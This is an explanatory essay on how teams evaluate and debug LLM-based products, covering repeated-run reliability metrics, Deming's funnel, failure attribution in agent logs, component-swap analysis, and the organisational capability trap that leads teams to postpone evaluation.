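If customers need the assistant to work every time, its average success rate over many runs doesn't show how consistently it succeeds on the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. An assistant that succeeds 75 per cent of the time on every task has a 42 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³).

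A different assistant could have the same 75 per cent average by always succeeding on three quarters of its tasks and always failing on the rest. Its pass^3 would also be 75 per cent. Comparing the average with pass^3 therefore shows whether failures are scattered across tasks or concentrated in particular ones.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 per cent of attempts, and it succeeded all 20 times on 47.5 per cent of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard, 20 successes in a row would have been very rare. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded on 57.4 per cent of attempts, only 9 points fewer, but it succeeded all 20 times on just 17.6 per cent of the tasks. A company choosing between them on one run per task would miss most of the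 difference in reliability.

Tasks with scattered failures are the ones that mislead a developer who makes an edit and asks again. Repeating each case and averaging the results helps. In a 198-question example from Miller, answering each question ten times instead of once cut the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang found that typical models had to differ by 11 points to count as significantly different when compared separately, 8 when paired, and 2 to 4 when paired and averaged over repeated answers. Repetition can't make up for a narrow set of questions, though. Asking about the boots a thousand times would measure precisely how the assistant handles that question, but not how it handles others.

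Judge models add another source of error, which repeating the assistant's answers does not reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined how much results depend on the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. In the two applications tested, standard errors that ignored those choices were 53 to 70 per cent too small. Adding cases narrowed the resulting confidence intervals without making them more accurate, so they missed the true value more often.

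### Deming's funnel

The useless edits so far have been harmless, but reacting to random errors can also make results worse. The statistician W. Edwards Deming showed this with a simple experiment. A worker drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a target on a table, and the marbles scatter around the target even though the aim is correct. Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* reproduces Deming's rules for the worker from *Out of the Crisis* (1986). Under the first rule, the worker leaves the funnel alone. Under the second, the worker moves it after every drop, by the distance of the last miss and in the opposite direction.

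The second rule doubles the variance of the misses, although it sounds sensible. If the random errors of successive marbles are e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, the first marble misses by e₁ and the worker moves the funnel to −e₁. The second marble then lands at e₂ − e₁. Correcting for that miss puts the funnel at −e₂, and the third marble lands at e₃ − e₂. Every miss after the first combines two independent random errors, whose variances add, so the typical miss is 41 per cent larger than if the worker had left the funnel alone.

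A developer who edits the prompt after every complaint is roughly following the second rule. If the assistant's mistakes are random and its failure rate is steady, each complaint provides little evidence about what to change, and each edit can disturb answers that were fine. *Deming's funnel problem* gives a better procedure, in which one drops several marbles without touching the funnel and then corrects once for their average miss. Similarly, the shop would collect a batch of conversations and see what usually goes wrong before editing anything.

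The doubling itself does not carry over to prompt edits. The worker knows exactly how far and in which direction each marble missed, and moves the funnel by that amount. Someone adding a sentence to a prompt can't match it to the error in this way. The sentence may do nothing, fix the mistake for good or break something unrelated. Prompt edits also pile up, as they did in Lucy's prompt, whereas each new funnel position replaces the last.

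Deming's result also assumes that the aim is right on average. The shop's wasn't while the old help page was online, so deleting that page after a single complaint would have been correct. Treating every complaint as noise is also a mistake, and companies' post-mortems describe complaints that looked like normal variation but came from real faults.

Before editing anything, the developer can ask the system the customer's question ten times. If one answer in ten is wrong, a correct answer after the edit is almost no evidence that the edit helped. If all ten are wrong, the cause is persistent, and a few correct answers after a change are good evidence that the change fixed the problem for that question. The ten wrong answers do not show which part of the system to change.

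## Why a bad result does not reveal which part caused it

If the shop's assistant gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, the fault is persistent, but it could be in the help pages, the search, the prompt, the model or the code that connects them. A larger test doesn't identify the faulty part either. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) points out that a score of 75 per cent doesn't show how the other 25 per cent of cases go wrong. They may be unrelated errors or one recurring fault.

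This difficulty accounts for much of the results-actionability gap, which 17 of the 19 practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues had encountered.

### What 19 practitioners do, and where they get stuck

Van der Maden and colleagues held video interviews between February and May 2025 with six researchers, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two people in marketing. The products included a system that transcribes clinical conversations, a voice interface for cars and a tool for analysing legal documents. Van der Maden's team identified ten evaluation practices from the transcripts.

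| Practice | Interviewees who described it |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| Working out which qualities to evaluate | 14 |
| Choosing metrics that are practical and easy to explain | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Getting colleagues to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Making informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Turning one-off checks into reusable tools | 11 |
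| Persuading the company to make room for evaluation | 10 |
| Writing down methods and decisions | 6 |

Most of these people had plenty of evidence about their products, but far fewer described keeping a record of how they had judged that evidence. Without such a record, it is hard to compare this month's version of a product with last month's. Some of the evidence was also too coarse to diagnose a problem. An interviewee who worked on legal research said that a thumbs-down cannot show which of several specific errors the user encountered.

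The study also lists five challenges. Ten interviewees had trouble agreeing with colleagues on the purpose of an evaluation, 13 struggled to define a good result, and 13 had difficulty choosing a method. Ten ran into technical obstacles or had too few people to do the judging. Earlier studies had described these four challenges. The fifth, the results-actionability gap, was the most common and the only one that van der Maden and colleagues present as new.

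A bad result can be hard to trace for two reasons. Some results are ambiguous, such as a complaint that a chatbot is patronising. Others are precise but have too many possible causes. One data scientist said that the cause may be "the combination of these six things" rather than the call to the model, and that finding it takes a separate set of tests. Another asked, "Which dials do I change?" A researcher on an educational product said it was sometimes easier to redo the whole thing.

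Neither cause fully explains one example from the study. The interviewee whose team had chosen to measure groundedness asked the developers what they would do if the score was 0.5. They didn't want to answer, and the best she got was "we'll monitor for trends". Even if an engineer could have traced that score to the search, the team had not decided what score would be bad enough to act on. The results-actionability gap therefore includes both an engineering problem and a management problem, and the figure of 17 out of 19 does not show how many people had each.

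The interviews also relied on what people said they did, without observing their work. The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, which probably favoured people who already cared about evaluation, and they acknowledge that they may have missed teams that had given up on it. Only seven of the 19 interviewees were software engineers or data scientists, so some of the others may have described faults that a colleague with access to the traces could have located. But simple arithmetic also shows why faults are hard to trace.

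### How a better part can make a worse product

Suppose the shop's search finds the right help page for 70 per cent of customers' questions. Given the right page, the model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time. Without it, the model still answers correctly 10 per cent of the time, using general knowledge of how shops work. The assistant is then right 66 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

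A developer sets the search to return twenty pages instead of three so that it misses fewer relevant ones. The search now finds the right page for 85 per cent of questions, and anyone who tested only the search would approve the change. But the model has to pick that page out from nineteen others, and its accuracy when the right page is present falls from 90 to 70 per cent. When the right page is missing, its accuracy is 10 per cent, so the assistant is now right only 61 per cent of the time overall (0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.1).

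Engineers call parts like these entangled, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the others. The figures for the shop are invented, but experiments have found the same effect. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), the small model Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer to 52.5 per cent of questions when given only the passage containing the answer. When the researchers added 19 passages that ranked highly in the search but did not contain the answer, the figure fell to 24.5 per cent. When they replaced 15 of the 19 with low-ranked passages, it rose to 30.5 per cent. The number of passages had not changed, so part of the drop came from how relevant the wrong passages looked.

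*The Power of Noise* (2024) reports that a single passage of this kind could reduce accuracy by as much as a quarter, and concludes that changing the search method alone would not solve the problem. Newer and larger models may be less affected, but a team can find out only by testing the search and the model together.

Sometimes no part is faulty. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions among components that all work as designed, so checking each component can't replace checking the whole system. The wrong answer about the boots was close to this, since the search and the model had both worked as intended.

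### Replacing one part with a perfect one

A team can find out how much a part matters by replacing it with a perfect substitute and testing the whole product again. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) developed this method for an image-captioning system in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*. People did by hand what a repaired component would have done, and the researchers measured how much the captions improved. The designers could then see which repair was worth making before they built it.

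To simulate a perfect search at the shop, someone would look up the right help page for each test question and give it to the model. To simulate a model that always uses the right page correctly, a person would write the answer whenever the search had found that page and leave the model's other answers unchanged.

| Version of the assistant | Calculation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 | 66% |
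| With perfect retrieval | 1 × 0.9 | 90% |
| With perfect use of the right page | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 | 73% |

A team that reads only the assistant's answers sees a model writing wrong sentences, and may well pay for a better model. But even a model that never misused the right page would add only 7 points, while perfect retrieval would add 24. Even raising retrieval's success rate from 70 to 80 per cent would bring the assistant to 74 per cent, slightly more than it would reach with that better model alone.

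The two gains add up to 31 points, but the assistant is 34 points short of perfect. The team gains the other three points only by making both repairs, because in 3 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.1) the search misses the page and the model would have misused it anyway. This is entanglement again, in a mild form, because improving the model adds 10 points instead of 7 once retrieval is perfect.

A swap also needs fewer test cases than most comparisons if the fault is large. By the formula for comparing two versions on separate sets of cases, the team needs about 43 cases per version to detect a rise from 66 to 90 per cent, but more than 670 to detect a rise from 66 to 73 per cent.

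Researchers have used perfect retrieval for several years to separate search failures from model failures. *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (2022) found that one system's search usually missed some of the statements the model needed, and that the model answered correctly more often when the search found them all.

The same method can also trace a bad result to the model rather than to retrieval. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested a small model, with seven billion parameters, on questions with and without retrieved passages. Ordinary retrieval raised its accuracy by 8 points on the 81.5 per cent of questions that it could not answer from memory. On the other 18.5 per cent, accuracy fell by 51.2 points because the passages distracted it. Overall, accuracy fell by 3 points. Even with perfect retrieval, the model did only 4.2 points better than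 with none. A team with this product could spend months improving its search and gain very little.

Swapping in a perfect substitute for one part shows where a fault is, but not why it happened. If the shop's developer gives the model the current returns policy and the answer comes out right, the fault lies in what the model received. The developer still has to open the trace to find out that the cause was an old help page rather than a poor search. For some qualities, there is also no perfect substitute to swap in. The developers of the patronising chatbot could not look up a perfect prompt the way the shop's developer could look up the returns policy.

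### Looking for the step where an agent went wrong

Swapping parts is harder when the product doesn't use its parts in a fixed order. An agent chooses what to do next and may take dozens of steps, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. If the shop's assistant looks up the wrong order, it may then apply the returns policy correctly, but to the wrong pair of boots.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error in a failed run as the earliest mistake that, if corrected with the previous steps left unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers compiled Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent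 of their labels.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once, and the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time. Even then, it found the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent of cases on average, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing.

Models have since improved, and Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on part of the same collection in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 220 new failures from three agent systems for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. The table gives the best result for each measure, which did not always come from the same model or method.

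| Study | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, short logs | about 63 | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long logs | about 28 | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The results for long logs are imprecise, since finding the right step in 11 of 28 logs gives a Wilson interval from 24 to 58 per cent. Even so, the best current models clearly do much better than GPT-4o did, though they still miss the decisive step in about half of short runs and more than half of long ones.

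Some of the remaining difficulty comes from poor records. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues recorded both, along with a description of the system. When they hid the inputs and the description from the model looking for the fault, its accuracy at finding the faulty step fell from 30 to 17 per cent. At the shop, if the log left out the retrieved pages, the wrong returns period would look like something the model had invented.

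Early mistakes are the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, where a central agent plans and assigns the work, the decisive error usually came near the start. Chen and colleagues' method found 52 per cent of the errors in the last third of a run but only 8 per cent of those in the first third. A bad plan may not look wrong until a later step that depends on it fails.

Experts also disagree about what counts as the cause. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently read 289 failed runs and flagged every step they thought contributed to the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2 per cent of the flagged steps, and 56.1 per cent were flagged by only one expert. In one example, an analyst thought the agents should have searched the web first and blamed the step where they wrote code instead, while another found that approach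 acceptable. The paper concludes that models scored poorly on the Who&When benchmark because it accepts only one right answer, not because the models lacked ability.

This is probably only part of the explanation. The newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored far higher than GPT-4o against the same kind of single-answer labels, so ability must have mattered too. How much experts disagree also depends on their task. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three annotators on practice examples and asked each to pick the earliest step where someone could usefully intervene. All three chose the same step in 74 per cent of runs. A team can therefore help its developers agree on causes more often by setting a shared rule for choosing them.

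Luan and colleagues also tested whether locating the step that caused a failure helps to repair it. They ran 200 web tasks on three agent frameworks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. When they reran a failed task, the same failure recurred only 68 per cent of the time, even with the model's temperature at zero. Most of the other reruns failed differently. They then tried restarting from the beginning, with up to three attempts and, in some versions, criticism of the failed answer. This repaired at most 6.9 per cent of the failures.

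They then applied the swap to a single decision by replaying each recorded run up to a suspicious step, changing that step and letting the agents continue from there. A single attempt repaired only 20.15 per cent of the failures, though that was about three times the rate for starting again.

Another approach is to identify what kind of failure occurred instead of where. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives the MAST taxonomy of 14 failure modes from a close study of 150 traces. The modes fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and failures to check the result. Annotators applied the modes consistently. The full collection has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks.

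MAST's categories don't fit every failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident forecast because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. This clearly belongs in MAST's group of checking failures. In another case, the agents settled on a midpoint between their views, a failure that matched no single MAST mode.

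The most useful of these findings for a product team may be that attributions are more reliable when combined across many runs. Zhang and colleagues' three methods were often wrong about individual runs of Magentic-One, but all of them correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures. A developer deciding what to work on next needs to know which part causes the most failures more than what caused any single one. This is also the reason for reading many traces and grouping the faults before changing anything.

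### The case for informal judgment

Based on their interviews, Van der Maden and colleagues suggest that manual checking may be a necessary adaptation to the way language models behave, and that it should be supported instead of replaced. Earlier researchers had regarded it as a burden, or as a stopgap until better metrics arrived.

They offer four reasons. Companies build specific products on general-purpose models, so public benchmarks reveal little about those products. The output varies from run to run, and people often disagree about what the correct answer is. Familiar metrics produce numbers that don't help teams decide what to do next. New evaluation tools can take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth.

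In one of their interviews, a researcher who worked on a voice interface for cars described sessions in which people thought aloud as they used it. The model would do something only roughly related to the request, and the technical staff would call it a bug while the user was delighted. Informal observation captured that reaction, whereas a test the engineers had written in advance would have recorded a failure.

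Informal judgment is good at finding surprises like this, but much worse at establishing how common they are or whether the new version produces fewer of them. Van der Maden and colleagues quote an interviewee whose product worked "two times in five", and present such variation as a reason evaluation becomes a matter of interpretation. But "two times in five" is a count, which a team can get only by repeating a test and recording the results.

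Their other reasons don't justify leaving judgments unrecorded either. If public benchmarks reveal little about a product, the team needs its own tests. If there is no agreed correct answer, a person can grade the same 50 conversations before and after a change. A team that finds the new tools too much trouble can use a spreadsheet, as the designer of the creative writing assistant did.

Van der Maden and colleagues would accept most of this, since they want teams to move from vibe checks to more systematic methods. The main disagreement is about whether human judgment will remain central once better metrics exist. They point out that practitioners relied on it in their study and in two earlier ones. Practitioners may have done so because human judgment is necessary, but they may also have been short of time or never learned another method, and interviews about current practice can't separate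 these explanations.

### Three strategies and their support

Van der Maden and colleagues also recommend three ways to close the results-actionability gap, based on teams they call successful. They do not say how they measured success, and they give no before-and-after comparison for any of the three.

They advise teams to plan the evaluation while designing the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would notice that failure and what it could then adjust. This advice rests mainly on two interviewees. One, a data scientist, used a method from safety engineering to tie every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken. The other, a software engineer on a healthcare product, said that the evaluation tools have to be ready before anyone builds the features, but also that his team's own evaluation was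 "definitely not in a place where it's been formalized". The advice is sensible, but knowing which requirement the product broke does not identify the component at fault. A product can break the requirement "Apply the 14-day limit" because of the search, the model or a wrong date in the shop's code.

They next recommend keeping notes and reviewing them regularly, with experts explaining why an answer is wrong instead of only marking it. The healthcare team reported that its records had saved it weeks, while people elsewhere complained of redoing the same work on every project. The recommendation is plausible and takes little effort to try. The paper gives no figures to support its further claim that a team's tenth project will take a fraction of the evaluation effort of its first.

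The last recommendation is to change one thing at a time and measure the effect before changing anything else. The only support for it in the interviews is an example of a team doing the opposite, the educational team that often threw everything out when it couldn't isolate a problem. The logic is sound, because if two things change at once, nobody can tell which made the difference. But the method can fail when the parts are entangled. Suppose the shop is also considering a stronger model that does no better than the current one with three pages but keeps its 90 per cent accuracy with twenty.

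| | Three pages | Twenty pages |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 66% | 61% |
| Stronger model | 66% | 78% |

A developer gives the current model twenty pages instead of three, sees the score fall, and undoes the change. The developer then tries the stronger model with three pages and rejects it too, because it costs more and the score stays the same. The assistant works best with both changes together, which one more test run would have shown.

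## Why organisations put off measurement

The shop's developer could save the customer's message about her boots as a test case in a minute. Teams often leave such work undone even when they know it is worth doing, and manufacturers did the same long before AI products existed. Repenning and Sterman (2002) tried to explain why in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*. Their example was total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of defects. Companies that took it seriously outperformed their competitors, yet fewer than 10 per cent of the Fortune 1000 had a well-developed programme.

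### The capability trap

The simplest version of the theory appears in an earlier article by Repenning and Sterman (2001), *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. Output equals hours worked multiplied by capability, the amount of usable work people produce per hour. Working 20 per cent longer each week might raise output by 20 per cent, but only while the overtime lasts, whereas greater capability makes every later hour more productive. However, capability declines as machines wear and procedures go out of date, and only time spent on improvement rebuilds it. The benefits take a few months to appear in a simple process and several years in one as complex as product development.

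When output falls short of its target, people can work longer, but only up to a point. After that, they can free more hours only by skipping maintenance, training and experiments. Output rises at once, because capability takes time to fall. Months later capability has dropped, output is short again, and there is even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. To escape it, an organisation has to accept lower output for a while, because time spent on improvement is taken from production.

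The theory separates defects from the problems that create them. A blunt cutting tool, for example, spoils one part after another until someone replaces it. The shop's old help page was the problem, and each wrong answer it caused was a defect. People tend to deal with defects first because they can see them and correcting one brings a quick and certain result, while a search for the cause may take weeks and find nothing.

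Managers can make the trap worse by misjudging why output fell. They have to decide whether the process or the workforce is at fault, and they tend to blame the workers because they can see them, whereas the cuts that caused the fall happened months earlier.

Repenning and Sterman give the example of a team that needs six more productive hours from each person every week. The manager puts pressure on the workers, who find two hours by cutting breaks and web surfing and the other four by dropping improvement work. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and concludes that the workers had been wasting six hours a week, three times the true figure. When capability later declines, the workers seem to be slacking off again, so the manager applies more pressure, which worked last time. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error.

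### Two programmes under one executive

The theory came from a study of an American carmaker's division that designs and makes electronic components. The researchers held 64 interviews with 56 people about two improvement programmes led by the same executive, and compared the accounts with company records.

The first programme aimed to make production faster. Managers had been judging supervisors every day on output per worker, so supervisors kept their machines running whether or not anyone needed the parts, and some built up secret stocks. The executive found that one product took 18 days to pass through the factory, but workers added value to it for only 0.5 per cent of that time. Staff had meanwhile been trying to cut the time parts spent on one machine from 20 seconds to 10.

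The division first required each plant to measure what share of its production time added value, which meant walking the shop floor and asking whether each step did. Between 1988 and 1995, the average production time fell from about 15 days to less than one. The division no longer needed two of the five factories it had planned, which saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

The second programme was for product engineers, who were asked to follow a stricter process and document their designs in a shared library for others to reuse. The library was almost empty at first, and the engineers on the pilot project lacked computers powerful enough for the new design software. They still had all their old tasks, too. One engineer said that missing a launch was "the only thing they shoot you for around here". The engineers dropped much of the new process to meet their deadlines, and none of those interviewed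 thought the programme had materially affected their job.

Managers blamed a lack of discipline, and the programme's leader blamed the culture of "Western" engineers. The engineers said they had no time. They also learned to hide bad news and called the weekly progress meeting the "liar's club" because everyone there claimed to be on schedule.

Repenning and Sterman attribute the different outcomes mainly to timing. Production took less than a month, so the first programme showed results quickly, whereas development projects took more than three years. They predict that the trap is most likely where improvement takes a long time to pay off, many other things change in the meantime, and people have no time to spare. But the programmes also differed in their aims and in how well the company equipped people to carry them out, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing. Repenning and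 Sterman acknowledge that two programmes in one company, described from memory, are a narrow basis for a general theory.

They report seeing the same pattern in almost every organisation they have studied, and others have applied the theory more widely. *The Capability Trap*, a conference paper, uses it to connect child abuse, a fatal bridge collapse and the American health care system. A theory this flexible will fit most struggling AI teams too, so a resemblance is weak evidence that it is true of them.

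### The trap in an AI team

The numbers in this example are invented. Two teams each work five days a week, and each day spent on prompt fixes produces two fixes. A fix lasts if it cures the fault without breaking anything else. Half of all fixes last at first, but this share falls by one percentage point a week as the prompt grows longer and harder to change safely.

One team spends all five days of the week on fixes, while the other spends four days on fixes and one on writing and running tests. The tests make no difference for the first four weeks, but from the fifth week they add three percentage points a week to the share of fixes that last.

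| Week | Lasting fixes that week, no tests | Lasting fixes that week, with tests | Total so far, no tests | Total so far, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 19.4 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 37.2 | 32.2 |
| 14 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 81.0 | 97.4 |

The team with tests doesn't outperform the other team in any week until week 8, and its total doesn't catch up until week 14. If the tests added only one point a week instead of three, it would catch up in week 26. A manager who compared the teams after seven weeks would find the team with tests about five fixes behind and might reasonably cancel the testing.

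In practice the manager would not have this table, because a team without tests can't tell which of its fixes last. The manager can see only that one team closes ten tickets a week and the other eight, and that this is the same in week 20 as in week 1. If the second team gives up its testing day, it starts closing ten as well, and the decision looks like a success. The car factory could at least count its finished parts, but an AI team that has put off evaluation lacks the figures that would show how much harm the delay is doing.

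The experience of AI teams directly supports some of this. Rechat's developers found that when they fixed one of Lucy's failures, others appeared, and Anthropic describes the same loop among teams that discover problems only in production. But none of the studies of AI teams described so far followed a team long enough to see whether its capability declined, so the rates in the illustration are guesses.

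There is no comparable evidence that managers of AI teams blame poor results on lazy developers. The wrong explanations in earlier sections mostly involved the model, the prompt or the users, perhaps because researchers mainly interviewed the people who build the products, who are unlikely to blame their own laziness. The carmaker study included both managers and the people who worked for them, and the two groups disagreed.

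Judged by Repenning and Sterman's three conditions, the prospects for AI teams are mixed. Tests bring benefits much sooner than a new way of designing car parts does. According to Anthropic, the developers of Bolt, an AI product for building apps, had a working evaluation system within three months. But models, prompts and users all change in the meantime, which makes it hard to credit an improvement to the tests. A team already busy with complaints will also have little time to write tests.

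### Nurses who fix the same problem every day

People can leave the causes of problems in place even when no suspicious manager is pressuring them. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals and on interviews with 12 nurses. The researchers chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, and the ninth was in the middle of a programme of change.

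They recorded 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication, and the other 166 were problems that interrupted the nurses' work, such as missing supplies or information. For 93 per cent of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to carry on caring for the patient. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, which may have left that unit short. At other hospitals, nurses reported sending for linen by taxi.

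The researchers counted even telling someone who could look into the cause as going further, but only 7 per cent of responses qualified. One came from a nurse whose colleague had left a specialised intensive-care bed on her ward. She returned the bed, then rang the colleague's manager to explain the mistake so that it would not happen again. She began the call by saying that she did not want to get anyone into trouble.

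The nurses did not lack effort or skill. Nine out of ten of those observed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, for 45 minutes on average. Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually consider strengths: nurses' pride in solving problems themselves, units with no spare staff time, and managers who left nurses to work independently. In the interviews, 70 per cent said their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions on their own. Coping took an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift.

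The shop's developer behaved much like these nurses. Adding a line to the prompt helped the next customer who asked about the deadline, but nobody else learned about the old help page. A developer who closes tickets quickly also looks good at the job. The comparison is imperfect because a nurse can't leave a patient waiting while she investigates a linen shortage, but a developer can usually spare ten minutes to open a trace. The observers may also have missed problems that nurses raised after their shift. But the hospitals were chosen for their good nursing, so bad staff are unlikely to explain the result.

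### Costs now, rewards elsewhere

Anthropic says the growing value of evaluation is easy to miss because the costs come first. One benefit appears only when a better model comes out. Teams with tests can switch to it in days, while those without face weeks of checking. Anthropic gives no data for this comparison, and it sells models, so it gains when customers upgrade quickly.

Lack of time and money was already a common complaint when these products were new. Interviewees in *Building Your Own Product Copilot* (2023) often lacked the resources to create and run benchmarks. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms Caused by LLM-Based Systems* (2025) studied people who check for harms such as stereotyping. One participant said it was hard to get time even to look for tests that probably existed already. Four said they had little incentive to measure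 these harms, especially compared with failures in quality of service.

Some teams overestimate how much work evaluation takes. Anthropic has seen teams put off testing because they thought they needed hundreds of test cases, when a few dozen would have been enough to start. Others may treat evaluation as an optional extra they can cut from the budget. In a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Husain compares evaluation to debugging, which nobody lists as a separate budget item.

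Companies also tend to reward people for launching products and rescuing troubled projects. A project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had been promoted for delivering projects under duress, and the title of their article quotes an engineer at a car company: "Nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened". The evidence from AI teams is thinner. One of the designers interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said that an early project has to make the best possible case in the "internal ideas marketplace", and that user studies matter at that stage only if they strengthen the case. An impressive demonstration does that better than a list of failures. Ten of the 19 interviewees described having to argue for doing any evaluation at all.

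When a product is close to launch, people have a reason not to want evaluation results. A data scientist in the same study said that when findings arrive late, "everybody just goes: Nope! We're pushing it live". The team promises to deal with the problems afterwards, but according to him it ends up with "known issues that nobody's ever going to invest in". If the same findings had arrived months earlier, the team might have needed only a week's work to address them, without missing its launch date. Putting off evaluation therefore makes bad results more disruptive, which gives people another reason to avoid it.

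### Who is responsible for the answer

At the shop, customer service staff maintain the help pages, engineers run the search, the product team writes the prompt and an outside company supplies the model. All of them can do their jobs properly while the assistant still gives wrong answers about returns. Similarly, in the hospital study, about nine in ten of the nurses' problems involved a breakdown in getting information or materials to them, and several nurses blamed other departments.

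People in different roles may mean different things by a good answer. One interviewee called a meeting to settle what her team was evaluating, and found that the designers and product managers were talking about the user's experience while she and the AI engineers were talking about "something very different". A researcher in legal services said his employer worried most about invented facts, while the software vendor, the users and the technical staff each had other concerns. A test written by one of these groups may seem irrelevant to the others.

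Organisations sometimes shut out the people who know what a good answer looks like. Husain describes an educational software company whose product manager was an expert in how people learn. She explained her teaching principles in slides for the engineers, who turned them into prompts. She could have written the prompts herself, since they were in plain English. At an education company, teaching specialists also kept quiet in meetings because the engineers talked about building "agents", when the job was really to write a prompt.

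Husain says he has seen jargon exclude lawyers, psychologists and doctors in the same way. Experts are not always excluded, though, as 15 of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed worked with them. Their complaints were more often about cost, with three saying that experts were expensive to recruit. One said that colleagues who tested the product found the work boring.

Engineers are still discussing who should write the tests. QCon AI's *Agent Evals Your Whole Org Can Write and Keep Running* (2026) announces a talk by Emrick Donadei, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who considers the organisational problems the hard part of evaluation. An expert may know what a good answer is while an engineer controls the system that runs the tests, so Donadei proposes a format that experts can fill in without an engineer's help. He also warns that evaluation has to continue after whoever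 set it up leaves. If one enthusiast runs all of a team's tests, the team may be back to spot checks a month after that person leaves.

### Buying a tool instead of reading the answers

A company can buy an evaluation tool without settling any of these questions. One of Husain's clients proudly showed him a dashboard of ready-made metrics. Husain considers such metrics worse than none because they make a team feel that it is measuring something useful. In *Stop Blaming the LLM-as-Judge*, Yan similarly criticises teams that expect another tool, metric or judge model to save their product. He thinks they are avoiding the work of reading outputs, labelling them and testing explanations for the failures, which a team has to keep doing for as long as the product runs.

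Buying a tool probably appeals partly because it is a task that can be finished. A manager can report that the dashboard is live, but reading customers' conversations never ends. Both accounts rest on personal experience, and they are not fully independent, since Yan calls Husain a friend in his newsletter and offers a discount on Husain's course. Neither shows that tools are useless to a team that already reads its traces.

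### When privacy rules hide the traces

Sometimes a team wants to read its traces and can't. *ENCO* (2024) describes a system for running AI assistants inside a large company that records how many conversations take place, how long replies take, which technical calls fail and how many stars users give. Each team decides whether to store the conversations themselves. A team that doesn't store them can see that someone gave its assistant two stars, but not what the assistant said.

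Even the companies that train the models have this difficulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Anthropic said it would build better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy.

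Unlike bad incentives, these rules protect customers and should stay. A team can ask users for permission when they complain, or remove names before storing conversations, as ENCO's developers do. Husain also recommends having a model invent realistic customer questions, mainly for teams that say they can't evaluate because they have no users yet. Invented questions let developers read complete traces without seeing anyone's private messages, though these traces can't show what a particular customer saw.

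### When it makes sense to wait

Putting off evaluation is not always a mistake, since manual testing and intuition can take a prototype a long way. Anthropic began developing its coding assistant, Claude Code, by making quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It added tests later, first for narrow matters such as whether answers were concise, then for harder ones such as whether the assistant made code more complicated than necessary. Bolt's developers started building tests when their product was already widely used. Both products succeeded, but both examples come from Anthropic, which would be less likely to choose failures when writing about its own product and a customer's.

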